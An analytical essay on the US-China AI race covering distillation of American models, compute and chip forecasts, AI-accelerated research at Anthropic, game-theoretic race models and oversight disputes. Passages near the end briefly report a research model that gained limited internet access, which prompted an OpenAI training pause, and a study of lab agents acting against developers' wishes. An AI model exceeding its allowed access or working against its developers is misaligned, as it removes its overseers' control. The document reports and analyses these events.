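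Many customers use American models through cloud companies, which can see who is making requests but may have promised not to share that information. Amazon guarantees that it won't share customers' inputs or outputs with the companies that make the models. Cloud companies profit from offering as many models as possible, including Chinese ones, so they have less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to look for distillers. They also have privacy obligations to customers who aren't distilling anything.

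Sharing threat reports helps when a rival spreads its requests across several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared such reports since about April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, a White House memorandum of 23 April, promised that the government would share information too. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, proposes minimum defensive standards for smaller model providers and cloud platforms.

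A report about Moonshot shows why AI companies need common standards for defending against distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays from Reuters that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. Reuters' source, a person familiar with Moonshot, said that safeguards had slowed the company's work. Defences at two companies make distillation harder but don't end it, and they shift some of it to companies with weaker defences.

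Hiding a teacher model's reasoning protects its most useful outputs. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on either a teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries that users see, and the copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes OpenAI's defences, and *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that simulated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

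OpenAI ran these tests itself, against attacks it thought of, and real attackers will try others. A student model can also still learn from summaries and final answers. Hiding the reasoning hurts honest customers, as O'Shei complains, because they pay for reasoning they can't read and lose what is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could work well, since a distiller might not notice until it had trained on the data. But it would be unfair to users who were wrongly suspected, because they would get worse answers without knowing why.

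### What governments can do

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defences can't deter a company that loses nothing when it gets caught. It proposes raising the penalties in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The president would then authorise sanctions on the people involved and bar American cloud companies from supplying the labs with compute for training. If the labs continued, the US would block them from almost all dealings with American businesses.

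Z.ai's record raises doubts about the first step. The Commerce Department put the company, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the US agencies, Z.ai had still distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A listing limits which goods a company can buy, so it's a poor deterrent for one that has already lost access to them.

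Stronger sanctions would hurt the labs more but carry greater risks. China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which the US has little capacity to process. The legal basis is also uncertain. IAPS suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires sanctions for serious thefts of trade secrets. A company would have to argue that text it sold to millions of customers was secret, and IAPS concedes that treating a model's answers as trade secrets would be a novel interpretation.

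Congress is considering a bill aimed at distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish companies that extract capabilities from American models without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. OpenAI has called for legislation and tighter export controls.

The White House has reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models outright. Anthropic opposes this, but it wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and limits on industrial-scale distillation. Chinese labs would lose some American customers under a ban, but it would not stop them from collecting outputs or make their models less capable.

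### The delay at Z.ai

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times cited two people on the delay, and one said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is the first reported case in which such safeguards delayed a leading Chinese model.

The US rule on overseas chips took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay to a Z.ai model due that month, though it could push the release into 2027. OpenAI's most effective protection for hidden reasoning arrived with GPT-6.2 Astra, also in November, so it is unlikely to be the cause either. If safeguards did slow Z.ai, they were probably earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the account closures that increased over the summer.

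The evidence is still weak. One anonymous person gave safeguards as a partial cause of the delay, and developers often finish large models late for ordinary reasons. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large, so Z.ai could still improve its models by other means.

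GLM-5.5's performance will be better evidence than its release date of how much Z.ai depended on American teacher models. If Z.ai depended on them heavily, GLM-5.5 should perform worse than expected for its size, especially at the coding and agent tasks that distillers have targeted. If it arrives a few months late but performs about as well as expected, distillation was probably a convenience that Z.ai could replace with more reinforcement learning, Chinese teacher models or human experts.

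### Selling a model or protecting it

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access. A lab could keep its best model for its own researchers, or offer it only to customers it has vetted. Suppose a follower needs five months after a model's public release to distil it and release a comparable one. If the leader first uses the model privately for six months, the follower's version comes out 11 months after the leader had the model. The gap between the public releases would still be five months, so outsiders would see no change.

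During those six months, the leader would earn nothing from its best model, and sales help pay for the next one's compute. Waiting could therefore weaken the source of a lead built on scale. The case for waiting is somewhat better for a lab whose advantage lies in its methods, provided rivals don't discover the same methods in the meantime.

Labs can also choose something in between, such as selling finished products while refusing the direct access that lets customers' software send prompts in bulk. Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to give up direct access, because so many businesses depend on it. Competition makes it even harder for a lab to restrict access. If Anthropic withdrew a model while Google kept selling one that was nearly as good, both Anthropic's customers and the distillers could switch to Google's.

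## How long can the US lead last under each answer?

Leads in compute and methods can be equally large today but last for very different lengths of time. A compute lead lasts as long as the leader keeps getting more chips than its rivals. To keep a lead in methods, the leader has to keep making new discoveries, because the lead ends once rivals learn its existing methods and train a model with them.

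### What each kind of lead depends on

Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader's chips alone put it 12 months ahead. If both triple their compute every year, the ratio stays at 10 and the lead stays at 12 months. If the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's, the lead runs out after:

years = log(starting ratio) ÷ log(follower's yearly growth ÷ leader's yearly growth)

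A follower that grows fivefold a year while the leader grows threefold needs about 4.5 years to catch up.

A change in policy could end the lead much sooner. Suppose the leader buys 20 more units next year, and the follower gains access to the same suppliers and also buys 20. The leader then has 30 units and the follower has 21, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.4. Once the follower has trained a model on its new chips, the lead falls from 12 months to about two. Developers add compute so quickly that one year of equal supply can erase most of an advantage built up over several years.

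A lead in methods expires even if no policy changes. In the earlier example, a private method that tripled efficiency gave a lab an advantage for only nine months. To stay 3x ahead permanently, the lab would need a new private 3x gain every nine months, or about 4.3x a year (3^(12/9)). It would have to find much of what the whole field finds, before anyone else does. Ho and colleagues estimated that the whole field gains roughly 3x a year, which is less than the lab would need, while Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is higher, at 10x.

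A lab that stopped making discoveries would lose its entire advantage in methods within those nine months. If it instead stopped buying chips when it had ten times its rival's compute, the rival would take about two years to catch up by tripling its compute every year.

### Anthropic's forecast

The US and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, according to Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026). To do so, Washington would have to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and deter distillation. In the paper's other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. The November rule on overseas chips has since met part of one condition for the longer lead.

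Anthropic released the paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). The company would also benefit commercially from the policies it proposes.

Anthropic cites a study that found that, under tighter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It also cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

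The Huawei figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They describe its high-output case, in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and falls to 1% in 2027. Anthropic therefore used the figures more favourable to China.

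### Will the difference in chip supply last?

Huawei has since made more chips than McGuire's median case assumed, but it is hardly any closer to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the median assumption, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and its chips are far more powerful. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its estimates.

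The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made HBM. The rest will use slower memory, smuggled HBM or foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

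In an older forecast that was more optimistic about Huawei, SemiAnalysis calculated that China's leading chip manufacturer could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This could be true without changing Epoch AI's conclusion, because the dies also need memory.

Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be about a seventh of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Huawei hopes to do better after that by stacking layers of processor circuits. US controls don't explicitly cover many of the tools for this, but Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030.

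Chinese labs don't depend only on Chinese chips, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much compute as the US, but adds that Chinese companies also rent an unknown amount.

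American licensing decisions could change the ratio of US to Chinese compute faster than Huawei can. The think tank IFP estimated that the US would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it allowed no exports and nobody smuggled chips. Selling China the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for the Chinese market, would cut this to less than four times. In the most permissive scenario, China would obtain slightly more than the US.

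AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China had about 15% of the world's AI compute and that countries other than the US and China had 10%. That leaves the US with about 75%, five times China's share. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production. It also estimated that Chinese companies spent a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025 and paid about 60% more per unit of compute, which implies that they got roughly a sixth as much compute.

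The table converts some of these ratios into months, assuming the leading labs in both countries use the same methods and get the same share of their country's compute.

| US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Source and assumption | Lead at 10x yearly growth in effective compute | Lead at 15x | Lead at 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | IFP, upper limit if the US sells B30As | 7.2 months | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
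| 5 | AI Futures Project, through 2027 | 8.4 months | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 11 | Study cited by Anthropic, tighter controls | 12.5 months | 10.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 31 | IFP, no exports or smuggling | 17.9 months | 15.2 months | 10.5 months |

The fivefold ratio gives a lead of five to eight months, which is close to most measured gaps, but the match could be a coincidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its estimate as accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because so little is known about rented and smuggled chips. A tenfold error would change the calculated lead by seven to 12 months.

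An 11x compute advantage reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range only at the slowest growth rate. At that rate, a 24-month lead, the top of the range, takes a 100x advantage in effective compute, so American labs would need another 9x from better methods. If efficiency grows 3x a year, that 9x equals two years of discoveries that no Chinese lab copies or matches. Blocking distillation would help American labs keep the full benefit of their compute, but it wouldn't increase the 11x ratio. A 24-month lead therefore needs secrets as well as scale, and Anthropic expects the compute advantage to produce those secrets.

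Epoch AI's April forecast was more cautious. It considered the gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls restrict China's supply and domestic production takes time to expand. It considered the outcome after that uncertain, since it depends on future controls, smuggling, renting and how much Beijing invests. The group's later work on Huawei makes a rapid catch-up in chip production look less likely before 2030, but it is no guide to what Washington will allow Nvidia to sell.

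The US also has to install the chips it keeps. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, expected the gap with China to widen if current trends held. But she warned that slow permitting and electricity shortages could hold back American data centres, and that the lead might be short-lived.

### Ding's objections and the Chinese replies

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects several of Anthropic's premises, including its forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In its new paper, the company expects transformative AI in 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him throughout that time that such systems were two years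 away.

Ding also disputes how soon new models would affect national power. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. Ding studied earlier general-purpose technologies and found that adoption was much slower. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces. He also points to a small OpenAI team that built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning it up. He doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the US, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

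These objections are mostly about how much a lead matters. If AI takes ten years to change the balance of power, a 12-month lead in 2028 matters less, and the risk that controls speed up China's own chip industry matters more. Rapid progress since the paper came out has weakened Ding's point about deadlines but not his point about adoption. AI can transform research at the company that built it long before an army reorganises around it.

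Ding also objects that Anthropic considers only two futures and treats American and Chinese AI as separate systems. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When companies can use models from either country, the country with the best model won't necessarily benefit most from AI.

Chinese officials and state media say that export controls are futile. Anthropic dismisses this as a likely attempt to influence US policy, and notes that executives at Chinese labs complain about a lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that his company has never been short of money and that its problem is chip bans. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap with the US may be widening. Executives could exaggerate a shortage to win state support or looser controls, but they know better than outsiders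 how much compute they have.

Fudan University's point that distillation can't explain Chinese advances in model design is harder for Anthropic to dismiss. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese labs have world-class talent, but attributes how close they are to the frontier largely to loopholes and distillation. If the labs' own inventions explain more of this than Anthropic thinks, closing the loopholes will extend the American lead by less than it expects.

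### When AI does the research

AI is now taking over some of the work of finding new methods, so discovering secrets depends more on compute. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

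METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models gives 1.4x.

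*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic has algorithmic secrets that its rivals could use, but nobody outside the company can estimate their value.

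Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked out how much faster the research itself must be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which compute for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally:

research output = √(experiment compute × labour)

For overall progress to double in speed while training compute grows no faster, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra assumes two to three times as fast. If experiment compute doesn't speed up either, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because each new discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Both numbers are rough, since Cotra's depends on the model she uses and people often misjudge their own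 productivity.

Under the same equation, AI systems that do research could make a compute lead more valuable. Suppose two labs have equally good human researchers, but one has 11 times the compute. If humans do all the work, that lab's research output is √11, or about 3.3, times its rival's. If AI does all the work, and each lab can run AI researchers in proportion to its compute, the output is √(11 × 11), or 11, times the rival's. Chip controls would then do much more than they do now to limit a rival's ability to discover methods.

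This is why Epoch AI warns that the capability gap could widen even if the compute ratio stays the same. But 11 times the research doesn't produce 11 times the progress, because new ideas get harder to find. The follower can also still copy some of the leader's ideas.

### Models that nobody outside can use

An AI system that can do research is also a private advantage if the lab doesn't release it, because rivals can't distil it or use it for their own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that unreleased models noticeably change the measured trend, with the recent internal models raising the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. On public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

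A lab that delays a release gives up revenue, but if the model can do AI research, the lab can use it privately to build the next one. Doubling the pace of research for six months would give the lab as much progress as it would otherwise have made in a year.

Governments may learn of such an advantage late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

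A privately held model that can do AI research is also the kind that Aschenbrenner thought most worth stealing. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies, so chip controls would limit the damage even after a theft.

Releasing a model gives away some of the advantage. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs use American models to speed up AI research as well as to collect training data. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum, a US policy institute. If Anthropic is right, such restrictions protect a research lead as well as making distillation harder.

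METR studied only Anthropic, and the evidence on Chinese labs is much less direct. Their lag in months stayed roughly steady as the frontier sped up after October 2025, so their models must have started improving faster too. AI-assisted research in China could explain this, but so could distillation of better American models.

### A shorter lead can be a larger one

When progress speeds up, the lead can shrink in months while growing in capability. On the ECI:

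gap in points = gap in months × frontier's points per year ÷ 12

A follower's capability gap can grow even as its time lag shrinks. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to 9.3 points. Something similar happened to Chinese models between November 2025 and May 2026.

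The lead in months matters most when a government needs time to prepare, for example to fix software flaws before a rival's model can find them. The gap in capability matters more in a direct contest, such as one side's AI hackers against the other side's AI defenders.

Faster progress also makes Anthropic's target harder to reach. If both sides speed up, so that effective compute grows 100x a year instead of 10x, an 11x compute advantage gives a lead of 6.2 months instead of 12.5. A 12-month lead would then require a 100x advantage.

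If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows in both time and capability. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's pace doubles, and the follower keeps its old pace. A year later, the follower is nine months behind, and the capability gap has tripled from six months of progress at the old pace to 18.

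## How does the source of the lead change the intensity of the race?

A developer that is far ahead can spend longer testing a model before it builds the next one and still keep its lead. Whether it does depends partly on what it knows about its rivals, and it can count their chips far more easily than it can learn their methods. Researchers have built formal models of how the gap between competitors and what they know about each other affect the risks they take.

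### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

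A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leading team wins with this level of safety:

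leader's safety = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader keeps to that level of safety, the runner-up would have to take more risk to win than winning is worth. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the chance falls to 40%.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give for a few cases.

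| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability. When enmity is high, knowing rivals' capabilities tends to increase the danger further. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes large risks if a single rival is close behind. At lower enmity, knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the danger instead, as in the first row.

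### When small leads decide the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

"Secrets or Scale" calls m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

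Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When two states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. In the paper's main example, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works. Scaling fits the first description, and the search for new methods fits the second. A race that rests on scale would then be both visible and decisive, the most dangerous combination in their model. This result, which applies to rivals who have no agreement with each other, conflicts with the assumption that transparency calms a race.

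In an extension of the model, the loser can cause a disaster too. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their own capabilities choose a safety level up to 45% lower than in the original model, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI, where a follower a few months behind also trains and releases powerful models.

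### Rivals who are behind but not hopeless

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that deploys its most powerful version early is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

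A follower that is very far behind has little to gain from taking risks, so it waits. But a hostile and fairly capable follower may cut corners on safety because it has no other way to win. If the hostile follower catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, which lowers the shared risk. The leader may also hurry to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

On this account, a lead of about five months could be more dangerous than either a tie or a lead of several years, depending on whether a developer five months behind could still win by skipping tests. Such a developer might believe it could if AI systems soon do most AI research.

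In the same model, safety research can increase the total risk. If it makes a risky technology slightly safer, states may deploy it when they would otherwise have waited.

### The assumptions that matter most

All three models assume that being first brings a very large prize. If countries adopt AI as slowly as Jeffrey Ding expects, they have much less reason to cut corners for a lead of a few months. The models also assume that safety work slows development. Some of it does, but making a model follow instructions reliably makes it a better product as well as a safer one.

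In these models, capabilities either grow on their own or stay fixed. States can't respond to a rival by buying more chips, bombing a data centre or signing a treaty. Those are the main things governments could do with information about each other, so the models are a better guide to how an unmanaged race feels to its participants than to the overall effect of openness.

### If scale decides

Rivals can see a large data centre being built and estimate its power use, which makes an agreement possible to check. Barnett describes a regime in which governments put all large clusters into monitored data centres, trace new chips from the factory, and use monitoring devices to confirm that nobody is carrying out a prohibited training run. If a state didn't trust the devices, it could insist that its rival switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, although both sides would then lose the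 use of the chips.

Such a regime is conceivable because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Chips outside them are harder to account for, because states may refuse to open military sites and smuggled chips leave no reliable records. Going by Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute, a tenth of the chips that the group thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 could train a similar model in about a month. Leaky chip controls therefore move hardware to places where an inspector would struggle to find it, a drawback that their supporters rarely consider.

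Visibility also gives each side a reason to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as a public achievement that intensified a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he revived it after the Soviet launch, and the US had a satellite in orbit about four months later. A government might react the same way if it saw its rival building a cluster twice the size of its own. But large clusters take time to build, so neither side should suddenly find the other far ahead in chips.

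Countries that can see a rival's data centre can also target it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world in which countries keep each other's AI projects slow by threatening to sabotage them. The threat works only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips in one place. The paper rates the risk of war in this world as high.

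This kind of deterrence is hard to reconcile with lab security. A lab's defences would have to be strong enough to keep its models from terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to watch its progress. RAND's highest security level would stop the rival from watching. If an American lab succeeded in protecting its methods, China could become less sure of what it was facing and more inclined to act early.

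### If secrets decide

Rivals who can't see each other's methods have to guess who is ahead. In 1957 the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, partly because Soviet leaders were exaggerating their arsenal. The US built quickly in response. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The US went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

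Fear of a rival's hidden progress also drove the atomic bomb project, whose scientists didn't know how little Germany had achieved. Albert Einstein later told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Secrecy doesn't always have this effect. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't also test it. They do suggest that the intensity of a race depends on how far each side thinks the other has got. A secret programme calms a race if nobody suspects it, but not if everybody overestimates it.

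The models AI labs sell show roughly what the labs could do a few months earlier, but rivals can't be sure what the labs have now. A rival watching for data center construction would get no warning of a method like the one behind OpenAI's o1. If the US lead rests on such methods, China has good reason to prepare for a sudden advance it can't foresee. The US has the same reason to worry about a Chinese lab that stops publishing.

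Agreements are much harder to verify in this case, because they would have to cover research as well as training. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme unnoticed. But a researcher can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state with no secret programme can't easily prove that it has none. AI systems that do research would weaken this approach, because inspectors couldn't find out from staff interviews what the systems had discovered.

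A different agreement might suit a lead that rests on knowledge. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps its promise because it gains from doing so. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two falls within a certain range. The leader must also be able to share useful knowledge without giving away the dangerous part. This is hard with general-purpose AI, because a method for training a better medical assistant may also train a better hacker.

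### Does a long lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argued for protecting American secrets partly on safety grounds. A lab can stop to fix a dangerous flaw if it is two years ahead, but may feel it can't if it is only two months ahead. Within its limits, Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports him, because in it the leader's safety level rises with the gap.

The counterargument is that efforts to lengthen the lead also make the follower more hostile. The formula divides the gap by enmity, so a wider gap leaves the leader less safe if enmity rises proportionally more. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.4. If new controls widen the gap to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so we can't tell from this example whether chip controls have made the race safer. But it does show that supporters of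 the controls need to address Beijing's reaction as well as how many months the controls add to the lead.

Stafford and colleagues add that a somewhat longer lead may make a cautious follower reckless. They advise against reading their results as a case for widening or narrowing gaps in general, and suggest reducing enmity may be the better policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more pessimistic, rating a US government project to win the race as high-risk both for war and for losing control of AI.

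The source of the lead also affects how much a leader loses by pausing. A lab with more chips than its rivals can keep buying them while it stops training, then regain much of its advantage with its next large run. A private method loses value during a pause because rivals can use the time to catch up. If rivals need nine months to copy the method and train a model with it, a three-month pause uses up a third of the time in which it gives the lab an advantage. A leader that depends on secrets therefore has a stronger reason not to pause than one that depends on chips, even if their leads look equally long.

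### Have leaders slowed down?

Several pauses in 2026 offer some evidence, though none is a clear case of a company giving up some of its lead for safety. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. The company later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

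The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Chinese models were about five months behind in July, so OpenAI could pause for that long without losing its lead over them. It had no such margin over Anthropic. OpenAI stopped anyway, which is mild evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, in which a close rival drives precautions down to almost nothing. But the September pause was a response to an incident, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop for months if its researchers only wanted more time.

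Anthropic may have gone further by pausing the release of its next frontier model. A British MP referred to this decision in a written question of 30 November, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), and the minister neither confirmed nor disputed it in reply. Pausing the release would not stop development, since the company could still use the model for its own research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and in early December he proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving their own successors. Anthropic describes some voluntary steps in that direction, but METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic wants a speed limit for everyone but keeps accelerating while there is none, much as the race models predict a leader would.

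### Secrecy against oversight

Outsiders can judge whether a leader should slow down only if they know what it has built. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company gave it roughly the information a competitor would most want: internal measurements from each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

The terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what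 they covered.

METR also reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might disagree. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. He considers the deletions an acceptable trade for the assessment, but supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

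METR's earlier work went more smoothly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report notes it, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. They were probably more open because evidence about how agents misbehave is embarrassing but doesn't show rivals how to speed up their research, as evidence about why research is speeding up can.

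The conflict has since reached the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

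Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee privately. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on principle, since METR's staff read the evidence without making it public. Anthropic's worry has some basis, though, because a parliamentary committee isn't designed to protect secrets from foreign intelligence services. A small group of vetted officials or technical advisers could read the material with less risk.

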